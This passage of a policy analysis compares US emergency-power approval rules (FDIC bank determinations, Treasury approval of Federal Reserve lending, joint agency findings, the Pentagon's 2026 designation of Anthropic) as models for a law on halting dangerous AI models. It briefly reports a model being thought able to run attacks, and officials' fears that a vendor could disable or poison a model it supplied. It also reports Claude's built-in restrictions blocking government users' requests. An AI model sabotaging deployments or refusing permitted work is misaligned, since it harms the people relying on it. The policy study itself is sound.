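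The formal decisions came on Sunday 12 March. At some point that day Yellen held a videoconference with the heads of the financial agencies. They discussed what they were doing to protect depositors, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Readout* (2023). She met the President in the afternoon. At 4:49 p.m. an FDIC lawyer signed the staff memo recommending the exception, and the agency's general counsel signed two minutes later.

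The FDIC's board meeting was scheduled for 4:30 but began just after five and ended at 5:17. Two of the five directors were attending their first meeting, and the transcript, FDIC's *Meeting of the Board of Directors* (2023), records no questions from any director. Gruenberg said that every director had been able to review the cases beforehand. All five voted in favour. The Federal Reserve Board was also unanimous, and Yellen made separate determinations for Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank the same day.

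Before the FDIC's directors voted, Tetrick (2023) told them in the staff memo, *Systemic Risk Exception Recommendation*, that the Federal Reserve was expected to make a similar recommendation and that the Secretary expected to approve it. This coordination saves time because no agency has to wait for another's formal vote before starting work. It also makes the three agreements less independent than they look, since a director who might have objected knew that the other two institutions were expected to go ahead.

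No one voiced hesitation at the meeting, but the board did limit its approval. The FDIC's *Minutes of the March 12, 2023 Special Meeting* (2023) show that the board authorised the chairman to recommend the exception only for banks entering receivership. Staff had to tell every director about all bids for the banks, and no sale could go through without another two-thirds vote. According to the memo, the extra vote would give the board the final decision on how the FDIC used the exception. A director with doubts could therefore approve the urgent step on Sunday and still vote against any later sale.

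The first limit mattered for First Republic. The board's resolution covered that bank too, but Yellen's determinations did not. First Republic stayed open that weekend and failed on 1 May. The directors had prepared for its possible failure without committing the government to act. At the meeting, they also made a small correction, changing a "may" to a "will". A comparison of the draft with the final text suggests that the change was in the line about New York's regulator closing Signature Bank, a closure that was certain by then.

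GAO found that protecting the depositors probably helped to prevent further instability, though it could not separate this effect from that of an emergency lending programme the Federal Reserve announced the same day. The Congressional Research Service was less sure that the action had been necessary, noting that officials with broad emergency powers may have "itchy trigger fingers" and that other banks might have survived the withdrawals on their own. The FDIC estimates that its guarantee cost the insurance fund $16.7 billion, which it recovers through a charge on other banks. The unanimous votes do not prove that the keyholders were right, because nobody can know what would have happened without the guarantee.

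In 2008 the three keyholders also agreed to uses that stretched the statute. They relied on the exception for programmes open to healthy banks as well as failing ones, and GAO doubted the legal basis for part of this. All three wanted to calm the crisis, so none had much reason to insist on a narrow reading of the law. In 2010 Congress limited the exception to banks already in receivership.

GAO must review every determination that the Secretary makes under the exception, as GAO's *Federal Deposit Insurance Act* (2010) did for the first three. It has no duty to review cases in which a board refused, or in which an agency dropped the idea because it expected a refusal. The published cases therefore show how fast the keyholders moved when they agreed, but give little evidence of how often the need for agreement prevented action. A law on AI halts could fill that gap by requiring a record of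 each request and each refusal.

### What an AI halt could borrow

Prepared papers would be as useful for an AI model as for a bank. The FDIC's memo ran to eight pages and came with a draft resolution, so the directors only had to read and correct the documents and vote. An agency responsible for AI halts could write most of a similar paper in advance for each leading model, covering who uses it, who would lose a service, how the company would shut it down and which partial measures were available. In an emergency, staff would add the evidence of danger.

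Rehearsal would also carry over to an AI halt. Large financial companies must file plans for their own failure, and senior American officials practise with their British and European counterparts every two years, according to Dodd Frank Update. But it is hard to keep preparing to use a power that nobody uses. In 2023 the FDIC's inspector general found that the agency had not focused consistently on its Title II programme, and made 17 recommendations. By March 2025 the FDIC had fully dealt with seven of them, including one to set up a programme of exercises, and officials warned that planned staff cuts might delay the rest. An AI halt power could be neglected in the same way if several years passed without an emergency.

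The regulators of 2023 also had relationships and information that a new AI office would lack at first. They already supervised the banks, had examiners who could call them over the weekend, and had closed many smaller banks before. The nearest equivalent for AI would be direct access to a company's records of what its model was doing, and staff who could interpret them. Without that, each keyholder would depend on the company or a single agency for its facts, and requiring more keyholders to agree would add little.

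The weekend itself is much harder to reproduce. The FDIC considers late on a Friday afternoon the ideal time for a takeover, because most financial markets are closed until Monday and officials can work without prices falling in the meantime. It accepts that some companies will fail at other times. An AI model keeps running through the weekend, as would any attack it was carrying out. Officials could create a similar interval only by pausing the model first and deliberating afterwards.

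The decision of March 2023 was also easier to agree on than a halt would be. The government was giving depositors something they wanted, and the banks had already lost control of their businesses. A halt would take a working product away from customers who have done nothing wrong and from a company that may have the money and lawyers to fight back. Title II is a closer comparison because it can also be used against an unwilling company, but it has never been used, so there is no record of how quickly it works.

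However, a halt is easier to reverse than a receivership, which is a reason to require less agreement for it. Shareholders who lose their company to the FDIC are unlikely to get it back, whereas a company whose model was halted by mistake can switch it on again if it has kept the weights. The loss may be large, but it grows with each day the model is off, so officials can limit it by correcting the mistake quickly. Congress therefore had a stronger reason to require ten people to agree to a receivership than it would have for a halt of a few days.

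## Treasury approval of emergency Federal Reserve lending

The law that created the three-key determination also gave the Treasury Secretary a veto over an older emergency power, which officials have used many times. Section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act lets the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, lend to almost any business in a crisis, including nonbanks. Before 2010 the Federal Reserve Board could decide to do this alone, but since then it has needed the Secretary's agreement. There is therefore a record of the power's use both with and without a second keyholder.

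### What section 13(3) permits

The Board may use the power only in "unusual and exigent circumstances", and at least five members must vote to do so, according to the text the Federal Reserve publishes. The Board then authorises one or more regional Reserve Banks to lend. A Reserve Bank must obtain satisfactory security for the loans and evidence that the borrowers cannot get adequate credit from other banks. It must also lend through a programme "with broad-based eligibility", which rules out a loan designed to save one company.

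The emergency condition has rarely been much of an obstacle to lending. Congress wrote it in 1932, and neither the statute nor the regulations define it. In 1966 the Board invoked the power merely because some institutions might have faced unusual withdrawals, according to *Revising the Legal Framework for Non-Bank Emergency Lending* (2021), a report by the Committee on Capital Markets Regulation, a research group with members from finance, business, law and universities. Because the condition is so loose, whether the Fed can lend depends heavily on who has to agree.

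A programme needs five votes even when one or two of the Board's seven seats are vacant, whereas the two-thirds rule for receiverships requires fewer votes when a seat is vacant. Three governors can therefore block a programme when the Board is full, two can when one seat is vacant, and one can when two seats are vacant.

Congress defined the Secretary's role in one sentence, which bars the Board from establishing a programme without the Secretary's "prior approval". The sentence requires no findings or reasons and sets no deadline, so a Secretary can block a programme by saying nothing. The draft in the Treasury Department's *Additional Improvements for Financial Crisis Management* (2009) would have required "prior written approval", but Congress left out "written", so the statute does not guarantee a record of when the Secretary agreed.

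### Why Congress wanted a second keyholder

In 2008 the Board used section 13(3) for loans to support Bear Stearns, an investment bank, and American International Group (AIG), an insurer. The St. Louis Fed's *The Fed's Emergency Lending Powers Explained* traces both the approval rule and the requirement of broad eligibility to such loans. The Committee's report explains that Congress had concluded that the Federal Reserve had overstepped its bounds. The Federal Reserve (2020) also links the new limits to the receivership power that Congress created in the same law.

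The broad-eligibility rule does more than the Treasury's veto to prevent another loan like those to Bear Stearns and AIG. When the Federal Reserve (2015) wrote its regulations under the new law, it explained that the rule would now forbid such lending. The Treasury would probably not have vetoed the Bear Stearns rescue. Paulson (2008), then Treasury Secretary, wrote to the New York Reserve Bank in support of its loan for the takeover, and acknowledged that any loss might reduce the earnings that the Reserve Bank pays to the Treasury.

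That risk to public money is the main argument for giving the Treasury a say. *An Essay on The Fed and the U.S. Treasury* (Scott, 2021) argues that a loan with a significant chance of loss amounts to a spending decision, which in a democracy belongs to elected officials. Scott, a Harvard law professor, is also the Committee's president, so the essay and the Committee's report are not independent.

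Scott had earlier opposed the approval rule because it weakened the Federal Reserve's independence from politicians. He recalls that every Treasury and Federal Reserve official he spoke to privately disliked the 2010 restrictions. The economist Laurence Ball's account of the 2008 collapse of the investment bank Lehman Brothers also troubled him. According to Ball, Paulson pressed the Federal Reserve's chairman, Ben Bernanke, not to lend to the firm, although the Treasury then had no legal power to prevent a loan. If Ball is right, the Secretary had some informal power to block loans even before Congress required Treasury approval.

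Other officials worried that the Federal Reserve would lose its ability to respond to a crisis. Janet Yellen and Jerome Powell, successive Federal Reserve chairs, both opposed bills that would have restricted section 13(3) further, and Powell stressed the need to act "flexibly and nimbly". The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Reserve* records their objections and the opposite complaint from Jeb Hensarling, a former chairman of the House Financial Services Committee, who thought the 2010 law had failed to limit the lending. Yellen and Powell were arguing against additional limits, so their warnings do not show that Treasury approval had caused delays.

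### When Board members cannot be reached

It may be impossible to collect five votes overnight. Section 11(r) of the Federal Reserve Act, which govinfo publishes, deals with this in two ways. If fewer than five members are in office, all of them must agree. If there are enough members but some are out of reach, those who are available may act, provided that there are at least two of them and they are unanimous. They must find that:

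- circumstances are unusual and exigent, and the borrower cannot get adequate credit elsewhere;
- action is necessary to prevent, correct or reduce serious harm to the economy or the financial system;
- they have tried every available means of contacting the other members and failed;
- the matter cannot wait until they reach enough members for a normal vote.

The available Board members must record their findings in writing and send copies to the absent members and to the chairs of two congressional committees. The Board must be able to demand repayment of the loan at any time, so the full Board can reconsider the decision.

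The Board relied on this fallback for Bear Stearns. On the evening of Thursday 13 March 2008, the firm's managers told the Federal Reserve that the firm would probably have to file for bankruptcy the next day. The Board had two vacancies, so it needed all five governors' votes, but one governor was on the way back from Helsinki. The Federal Reserve's *Report Pursuant to Section 129 of the Emergency Economic Stabilization Act* confirms that the other four approved a loan on Friday. The New York Reserve Bank lent $12.9 billion against assets worth $13.8 billion and got the money back with interest on Monday.

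Minutes from the Federal Reserve (2008) show that all five governors voted on Sunday, two by telephone, on a second, larger loan to support the takeover of Bear Stearns. The fallback was needed for only one decision, but without it, one governor's travel could have blocked a loan that every available colleague supported.

Section 11(r) provides no substitute for the Treasury Secretary, whose approval became compulsory two years later. Two governors can now lawfully act for the whole Board at night, but they might still have to wait for the Secretary, or for a deputy with authority to approve the programme. A law on AI halts would therefore need to provide deputies for every official whose agreement is required, not only for board members.

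### How quickly approval came in 2020 and 2023

When the pandemic disrupted markets in March 2020, the Federal Reserve announced three emergency programmes in two days, all with the approval of Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin. On 17 March it announced programmes to buy commercial paper (short-term company debt) and to lend to primary dealers, the securities firms that trade directly with it. On 18 March it announced a third, to support money market funds. Officials had modelled all three on programmes from 2008, so there was less to design and less for Mnuchin to examine. On 23 March the Federal Reserve announced further programmes to support company bonds and consumer and business loans.

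These dates do not show how long Mnuchin took to approve each programme, because each announcement came after his approval. He might have taken an hour or several days.

The limit on how long approval could have taken is tighter for the Bank Term Funding Program, which lent to banks against their government-backed securities. The Federal Reserve announced it on Sunday 12 March 2023, two days after California's regulator closed Silicon Valley Bank. If officials began work on it only after the closure, the design, the Board's vote and the Treasury's approval together took about two days. The approval may have taken a very small part of that time. Yellen, by then Treasury Secretary, was working on the bank determinations with the same agencies that weekend, so she already knew much of what she needed.

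Requiring the Treasury Secretary's approval does not seem to have restrained the programme. Skinner, in *Financial Stability and Bank Agency Discretion*, criticises the Federal Reserve and the FDIC for acting together that weekend to protect far more deposits and debt than Congress had intended. If that criticism is correct, the approval rule did little to prevent the overreach, because the Secretary also wanted the programme.

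### Control over the terms

The Federal Reserve may have to accept a weaker programme to get the Treasury Secretary's approval quickly. The Secretary can refuse the whole programme over one condition, and the Federal Reserve is unlikely to abandon a rescue during a crisis to keep that condition. The Committee on Capital Markets Regulation concludes that the approval rule effectively lets the Secretary dictate the terms. Scott strongly believes that Mnuchin did so in 2020.

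The best evidence for this is the Main Street Lending Program for small and medium-sized businesses. Borrowers had to certify that they expected to meet their obligations for the next 90 days. The Federal Reserve's regulation requires only that they had generally paid their debts over the previous 90 days, and Scott doubts that the Fed would have chosen a stricter test on its own. The programme could buy up to $600 billion of loans but bought only $16.5 billion, even though credit conditions for such businesses were worsening. Mnuchin had told reporters that his base case was that the government would recover its money.

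But the Federal Reserve may have wanted some of this caution itself. Its vice-chair Randal Quarles told senators that the law allowed only loans that officials expected borrowers to repay. The Treasury was also covering potential losses with money from the CARES Act, the pandemic relief law of March 2020, and this would have given Mnuchin influence over the loan terms even without a veto.

Keyholders deciding on an AI halt could strike the same kind of bargain. One who thought a complete shutdown excessive might agree only to suspend a few customers' accounts. The others might accept that to avoid a longer argument, and the order would then be prompt and unanimous but too weak to end the danger.

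### The disagreement of November 2020

On 19 November 2020, about two weeks after President Trump lost the election, Mnuchin wrote to Powell about nine of the lending programmes. He wanted to extend four by 90 days and let the other five expire on 31 December, according to Bloomberg News' *Mnuchin asks Fed to return unused stimulus funds to Treasury*. The five included those for company bonds, state and city debt, and Main Street businesses. Mnuchin also asked the Federal Reserve to return $429 billion in unused Treasury funds, according to Scott.

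The Federal Reserve objected publicly, saying it would prefer to keep all the programmes as a backstop for a "still-strained and vulnerable economy" (quoted in PBS's *Mnuchin rejects renewal of some Federal Reserve emergency loan programs*). A day later, Powell (2020), in *Letter from Chair Powell to Secretary Mnuchin regarding emergency lending facilities*, agreed to return the unused money and repeated Mnuchin's legal argument without endorsing it.

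Mnuchin had argued that the CARES Act required the programmes to stop. Scott rejects this, as does Brookings' *What's next for the Treasury-Fed COVID-19 lending facilities?* (2020). The Act barred the Treasury from making new investments after 31 December, but the Federal Reserve's power to lend came from its own statute. This reading fits the Act's wording better, and it means Mnuchin chose to end the programmes.

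He could enforce that choice partly because of a rule that the Federal Reserve had written itself. The statute requires the Secretary's approval to "establish" a programme and does not mention renewal. The Federal Reserve's rule, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Availability and terms of credit* (2022), requires both five Board votes and the Secretary's approval to renew a programme. Without that rule, the Federal Reserve might have argued that the original approval was enough.

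Scott and the Committee go further, reasoning that a power to approve includes a power to disapprove, so Mnuchin could have terminated any of the programmes. The regulation gives their argument little support, because it lets the Board end a programme at any time but gives the Secretary no such power. Mnuchin only refused to renew programmes that were about to expire. His success shows that a keyholder can control whether a measure continues if it has an end date and needs fresh approval, but not that a keyholder can withdraw agreement before the measure expires.

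The refusal was hard to reverse. Axios' *Emergency Fed lending programs to expire under Mnuchin* (2020) reported concern that similar help would be harder to revive later. Brookings suggested that Yellen, the expected next Secretary, could restore the Treasury's money in January. But in December Congress barred the Federal Reserve from reopening the programmes for company bonds, municipal debt and Main Street businesses, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Reserve's Response to COVID-19*.

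It is harder to say whether the refusal did any damage. The programmes with CARES Act money had bought only about $40.5 billion of loans and other assets, roughly 2 per cent of their combined limit. But some of them had calmed markets just by existing, because investors knew that the Federal Reserve would step in if necessary, so the small amount of lending understates how useful the programmes were.

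The Federal Reserve still had other ways to act that did not need the Treasury's consent. Brookings pointed to its purchases of securities on the open market and its ordinary lending to banks. Under the same regulation, a Reserve Bank need only consult the Board before lending for up to 90 days against government-backed securities, so the safest emergency loans require the least agreement. The FRONTIER Act as introduced rules out other federal emergency restrictions on frontier models, so a veto in that bill would be harder for officials to work around.

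According to Scott, the Bank of England needs the British Treasury's approval to lend to a solvent firm that is at risk. In exceptional circumstances the Treasury can also break a deadlock by directing the Bank to make a risky loan, in which case the Treasury covers any loss. The US Treasury Secretary has no such power, so a programme the Secretary wants still needs the votes of five governors.

### From emergency loans to AI halts

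The lending record gives some support to the argument that requiring a second signature adds little delay when both sides want to act and affects the outcome when they disagree. The programmes of 2020 and 2023 came quickly, and the dispute of November 2020 ended the way the Secretary wanted. But this record, like that of the bank determinations, leaves out any proposals that officials dropped because they expected a refusal, and it would not show a day's hesitation before an approval.

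A second signature protects against abuse or error only when one official objects or asks for more evidence, and in those cases an order is also likely to take longer. It will not stop two officials who both want to abuse a power or have both misread the same evidence.

Like the bank determinations of 2023, these approvals provided help, so they were probably easier to agree on than a halt would be. Companies choose whether to borrow, and the regulation gives none of them a right to a loan. A halt order would bind a company against its will, so each keyholder's lawyers would want evidence that could hold up in court. The approvals of March 2020 and March 2023 therefore show roughly the fastest that officials could be expected to agree to a halt.

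The broad-eligibility rule makes favouritism harder because a lending programme must be open to at least five borrowers and can't exist to rescue particular firms. There is no equivalent rule for halts, because a halt order has to name a company. If Congress wanted to prevent officials from singling out a company for political reasons, it would have to rely more on other safeguards, such as a concurrence requirement.

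For emergency loans, Congress required an independent board to get approval from a member of the President's cabinet, because public money was at stake. Under both House bills on AI, the official who decides is already a cabinet secretary, so adding the Treasury Secretary would only bring in a second official who answers to the same President. To get a similar mix of political and independent judgement, Congress would need to require agreement from someone outside the cabinet.

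Vetoing the renewal of an AI halt would also have the opposite effect to vetoing the renewal of emergency lending. When Mnuchin refused to renew the lending programmes, businesses and local governments lost access to help. If a keyholder refused to renew a halt, the company could turn its model back on. That would correct a wrongful halt but could be disastrous if the model was still dangerous.

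## Joint findings and joint recommendations by several agencies

A joint finding requires two or more agencies to reach the same conclusion on the same facts before the government can act. If they disagree, the government can't act, however certain one of them is. This is a stricter requirement than the Treasury Secretary's approval of emergency lending, which the Secretary can give without making any finding. In a joint recommendation, officials must agree on their advice, but someone else makes the decision.

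A joint finding can require more agreement than concurrence does. Suppose the Commerce Department wants to halt a model because it thinks the model helps hackers, which Homeland Security doubts. Homeland Security wants to halt the same model because it thinks the model helps people design pathogens, which Commerce doubts. Both departments would concur in a halt order, but they could not jointly find that the model posed either danger. A statute that required only a joint finding of "catastrophic risk" might let them halt the model for different reasons, but one that required them to name the risk would not.

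### How two regulators split over bank plans in 2016

Under the Dodd-Frank Act, large banks must file resolution plans, also called living wills, which explain how they could go through bankruptcy without seriously damaging the financial system. The Federal Reserve and the FDIC review each plan. A bank risks penalties only if both agencies conclude that its plan is not credible or would not lead to an orderly bankruptcy.

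On 13 April 2016 the agencies announced their conclusions on the 2015 plans of eight of the most important US banks. The Federal Reserve's *Agencies announce determinations and provide feedback on resolution plans* (2016) names five banks whose plans both agencies had rejected. The agencies disagreed about the plans of two others.

| Bank | FDIC | Federal Reserve | What the bank received |
|---|---|---|---|
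| Bank of America, Bank of New York Mellon, JPMorgan Chase, State Street, Wells Fargo | Rejected the plan | Rejected the plan | A joint notice of deficiencies, with a deadline of 1 October 2016 |
| Goldman Sachs | Rejected the plan | Did not reject it | A joint letter on weaknesses to fix in its 2017 plan |
| Morgan Stanley | Did not reject it | Rejected the plan | A joint letter on weaknesses to fix in its 2017 plan |
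| Citigroup | Did not reject it | Did not reject it | Notice of lesser shortcomings to fix in its 2017 plan |

The five banks risked stricter regulatory requirements if they missed the October deadline, according to the text of the release on the research site beSpacific. Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley faced neither the deadline nor that risk. A post on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance explains that they received only a list of shortcomings because the agencies had not agreed on whether their plans were deficient. The Lincoln Daily News reported that the two banks had "sidestepped potential sanctions". Five of the eight banks received a notice of deficiencies because both agencies had to agree, but seven would have received one if a single agency's finding had been enough.

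Each agency rejected a plan that the other let through, so neither was simply the stricter one. They also had experience with the task. The Federal Reserve dates the first plans to July 2012, and the agencies had since issued guidance and sent the banks joint letters about a second round. They also summarised their 2016 conclusions in a common assessment framework. Even with the same documents, the same legal test and almost four years of practice, they disagreed about a quarter of the banks. A new AI office and its partner agency could expect to disagree at least as often.

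Neither Goldman Sachs nor Morgan Stanley has failed since, so it is still unknown whether the agencies' split spared them an unjustified notice or left a real weakness in place for longer. The agencies did agree to send each firm a milder letter. A halt statute could similarly let agencies that split over a complete halt adopt a lesser joint measure, such as closer monitoring. The 2016 results don't show how quickly agencies could agree in an emergency, because they were ruling on plans from the previous year and nobody needed an answer overnight.

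### The Pentagon's rules for excluding a supplier

The Pentagon's formal designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk tested a joint recommendation in a dispute with an AI company. The designation excluded Anthropic's products from procurement for sensitive military systems, but it was not a halt because, unlike the Commerce Department's directive of June 2026, it did not take any model off the market.

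The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) traces the power to the defence authorisation act for 2011. Congress was worried that the global trade in information technology had left military networks open to attack. The provision it passed, now section 3252 of title 10 of the U.S. Code, lets the Secretary of Defense (now styled Secretary of War) exclude a supplier from contracts for national security systems, but only if there is a risk that "an adversary may sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" such a system.

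Section 3252 does not give contractors the procedural rights they would have in an ordinary suspension. To exclude a contractor, the Secretary must instead consult procurement or other relevant officials and determine in writing that the exclusion is necessary and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. The Secretary must also explain the decision to committees of Congress.

The statute therefore asks only for consultation. The department's own regulation, *Determination and notification*, asks for a good deal more:

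1. The Under Secretary for Intelligence assesses the risk.
2. On the basis of that assessment, the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment and the department's Chief Information Officer jointly recommend a finding of significant risk.
3. The Secretary makes the written determination, with the concurrence of the acquisition under secretary.
4. The department sends Congress the joint recommendation, a summary of the intelligence assessment, and a discussion of the less intrusive measures it considered.

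The Federal Register (2013) had already set out the sequence in similar terms. On paper, any of three officials could stop a designation. The acquisition under secretary or the Chief Information Officer could refuse to recommend it, and the intelligence under secretary could decline to find the risk. But all three worked for the Secretary. And because the joint recommendation was required by a regulation, the department could have begun changing that requirement without going to Congress.

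### Decision first, papers afterwards

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's family of models, since 2024. In autumn 2025 the defence department told Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions and allow all lawful uses. Anthropic dropped most of them but kept its restrictions on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. From December, Emil Michael, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, exchanged emails and draft contract terms with Dario Amodei.

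At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on Friday 27 February to agree or be designated a supply chain risk. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel the company to supply its models, which would have meant treating them as essential to national security.

That Friday at 3:47 p.m., President Trump posted a directive telling every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was directing his department to designate the company. He also barred military contractors from doing any business with it and said the decision was final.

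At that point nobody had written the risk assessment or the joint recommendation. The only earlier document offered in support was a vendor's preliminary background report, dated the day before, and the court found no evidence in it of the supposed risks. Michael's four-page memo followed on Monday 2 March. On Tuesday, Hegseth signed the formal determination, relying on a joint recommendation from the two officials named in the regulation. They cited a risk analysis from the Chief Information Officer and attached Michael's memo, neither of which came from the intelligence under secretary.

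Michael therefore both assessed Anthropic and negotiated with it. In his memo, he warned that Anthropic might disable or alter its model during a military operation, and that the department would be relying on a black box under hostile control. He also counted the company's public statements against it. Two days after calling Anthropic an unacceptable threat to national security, he emailed Amodei about the contract: "I think we are very close here."

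An assessor with no part in the contract talks might have checked the technical claim first. Anthropic gave the court unrebutted evidence that it cannot reach, change or shut down a model once the department is running it. Michael repeated the warning about a shutdown in a court declaration on 17 March but left it out of his next one a week later. The government then argued that Anthropic might instead poison a future version. The intelligence under secretary might have caught the weakness in the shutdown claim before the designation, or might have signed whatever the Secretary wanted.

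### What the court could enforce

Anthropic sued on 9 March, and Judge Lin of the federal court in San Francisco suspended the measures on 26 March. On 27 August she gave summary judgment, a ruling made without a trial when the important facts are not in dispute. She found three breaches of the required procedure. Hegseth had stated that less intrusive measures were unavailable, but no document in the file discussed any. His letters to congressional committees left out the discussion of alternatives that the statute requires. The wrong official had supplied the risk assessment.

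Michael explained the last of these by telling the court that after reorganisations in 2025, his office had taken over supply chain assessments for AI because it had the expertise. That is plausible, as a research office may well understand a language model better than an intelligence office does. But Lin observed that Michael had not said the intelligence under secretary was unavailable, or that the department had amended its rule. A halt statute that names keyholders by title would run into the same problem after any reorganisation, unless it also provided for successors.

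The department conceded procedural errors but argued that they were harmless because Hegseth was plainly committed to his course. Judge Lin rejected this argument because courts excuse a mistake only if it clearly had no bearing on the procedure or the decision. She thought Hegseth might have changed his mind if he had received more complete information. If she had accepted the argument, a Secretary could have avoided the joint-recommendation rule by making up his mind before anyone recommended anything.

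She also used the required papers to judge the motive. They were dated after the announcement, so she inferred that officials had produced them to justify a conclusion already reached.

Beyond these breaches, Lin held that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, had given it no notice before acting, and had stretched the word "adversary" to cover a supplier that openly insisted on its contract terms. These further findings affected the remedy. The government wanted to keep the designation in force while the department corrected its errors. Lin refused, but she contrasted the case with earlier ones in which the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, had found only procedural errors and had left designations in place. A company that complained only of a missing assessment might therefore win in court and remain excluded. Congress could prevent the same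 outcome for halts by stating that a halt order has no legal effect without the required agreement.

Critics thought Lin had undervalued the military's problem. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, agreed with her that an appeal to national security cannot end judicial review, but argued that a vendor that reserves control over lawful military uses creates real uncertainty in operations. Thayer works at the America First Policy Institute and had filed a brief supporting the government in the related case in Washington. The concern is serious, and an assessment by the intelligence under secretary would have been the natural place to present the evidence for it.

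### How quickly other agencies complied

The President's directive did not ask any agency to make a finding, and several acted within days. On the same Friday, the General Services Administration suspended Anthropic's models on a platform that serves other agencies, and the Office of Personnel Management blocked access to Claude. On Saturday, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused a request to authorise a Claude model. On Monday, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that his department was ending all use of the company's products. Leaders at Homeland Security ordered firewall blocks, and offices at Commerce removed the products from their systems in early March.

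Judge Lin found that eight agencies besides the Pentagon had issued orders to stop using Anthropic's products, most within hours of the directive. Five more, including Commerce, had taken steps that she did not consider final. Yet Anthropic had dealt with the government for several years before that week without any documented supply chain concern.

An agency can change its own software quickly and cheaply, so these decisions are weak evidence of how it would handle a halt. But the list includes Homeland Security, Commerce and the Treasury, the departments most likely to become keyholders. The secretaries of Homeland Security and Commerce would decide under the two House bills. If the President had publicly demanded a halt that Friday, there is little reason to think any of the three departments would have refused to sign. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Securities and Exchange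 Commission also complied, although Congress designed both to be independent. The Supreme Court's removal decisions have put that independence in question.

### A second statute and the opposite result

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two statutes. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) points out that the second, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, is a separate authority. Challenges under it go directly to the D.C. Circuit.

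That court refused on 8 April to suspend the second designation while it heard the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the court as weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in how the military obtains AI during an armed conflict. If officials cited an emergency to justify a halt order, a company challenging it could expect judges to be similarly reluctant to suspend it.

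On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The majority found ample support for the department's fears. The restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, and a dispute over a military operation abroad had left officials unsure whether the model would perform as needed.

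Lin had seen some of the same history differently. She noted that when a commercial version of Claude refused requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, Anthropic worked promptly to fix the problem, and nothing suggested malice. She also held that Anthropic should have had a chance to respond before the exclusion, whereas the D.C. Circuit considered prompt notice and a fair chance to contest it afterwards sufficient. Lin found retaliation for public criticism, but the D.C. Circuit majority found that the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term.

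The wording of the statutes explains part of the difference. Section 3252 covers sabotage by "an adversary", while the 2018 Act covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or otherwise manipulate a product. The 2018 Act also lets the head of an agency delay notice to the supplier when an urgent national security interest requires immediate action. Lawsuits over AI halts may therefore turn more often on how the statute defines the danger than on how many officials must sign, because a broad definition gives a court fewer limits to enforce against those officials.

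Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. The court had not decided whether to do so by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would. Morse cited three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings for the executive. In California, the government appealed the March preliminary order in April. Both sides then asked the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. For now, Anthropic has defeated the designation under section 3252 but not the one under the 2018 Act.

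### What the joint recommendation added

The joint recommendation barely slowed Hegseth down, since the formal designation came two business days after his post. He didn't wait for the recommendation before declaring the harshest measure, a ban on contractors doing any business with Anthropic, effective immediately. The government later conceded that no statute authorised the ban. A rule about who must agree to an order can't restrain an official who announces something outside the rule, at least until a court steps in.

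The two officials who signed the recommendation also had little freedom to refuse. By the time they signed, their superior had publicly called the decision final, and the President had ordered the whole government to drop the company. Their agreement would have been worth more if the rule had required them to record their views before any announcement. A rule that barred anyone negotiating with a company from supplying evidence against that company would also have excluded Michael's memo.

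The intelligence under secretary had ample time to make the missing risk assessment, since on 5 March the department gave its own offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. If officials skipped a step in a fast-moving AI emergency, they could argue much more credibly that they had no time for it.

Judges are wary of second-guessing officials about threats to national security, but the regulation let the court simply check who wrote the assessment and when. But Lin did not suspend the measures until 27 days after Hegseth's post, and gave final judgment six months after it. A company that had to switch off its main model could lose many of its customers in 27 days. Under the FRONTIER Act as introduced, it might wait even longer for a court to act, because the bill limits court review of provisional orders.

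## How the number of required agreements changes errors and waiting time

The records from the banking and procurement precedents rarely include refusals, so they can't show how often a different threshold would have led to a better decision. But if we guess how reliable each official is, we can use a simple calculation to show how the threshold affects both kinds of failure. The figures in this section are illustrative, because nobody has measured how well officials recognise an AI emergency.

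### Three rules compared

Suppose each official agrees to a halt with probability 0.9 in a real emergency and 0.2 in a false alarm. If one official decides alone, these are also the probabilities of a halt. Suppose also that officials judge independently, so one official's mistake does not make another's more likely.

If three officials must all agree, these probabilities multiply. The chance of a halt falls to 0.9³ = 0.729 in a real emergency and 0.2³ = 0.008 in a false alarm. Under a two-of-three rule, a halt goes ahead if all three agree or if exactly two do, which can happen in three ways, depending on who refuses:

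- real emergency: 0.9³ + (3 × 0.9² × 0.1) = 0.972
- false alarm: 0.2³ + (3 × 0.2² × 0.8) = 0.104

The economists Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, gave the general formula for the chance that an organisation accepts a project. If each of *n* members approves with probability *p*, and *k* approvals are enough, that chance is the sum of C(*n*, *j*) × *p*^*j* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *j*) for every *j* from *k* to *n*, where C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* members out of *n*.

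The table applies the formula to 1,000 reports, of which 100 are real emergencies.

| Threshold | Chance of a halt, real emergency | Chance of a halt, false alarm | Missed halts | Wrongful halts | Share of halts that are justified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of one | 0.9 | 0.2 | 10 | 180 | 33% |
| One of three | 0.999 | 0.488 | 0.1 | 439.2 | 19% |
| Two of three | 0.972 | 0.104 | 2.8 | 93.6 | 51% |
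| Three of three | 0.729 | 0.008 | 27.1 | 7.2 | 91% |

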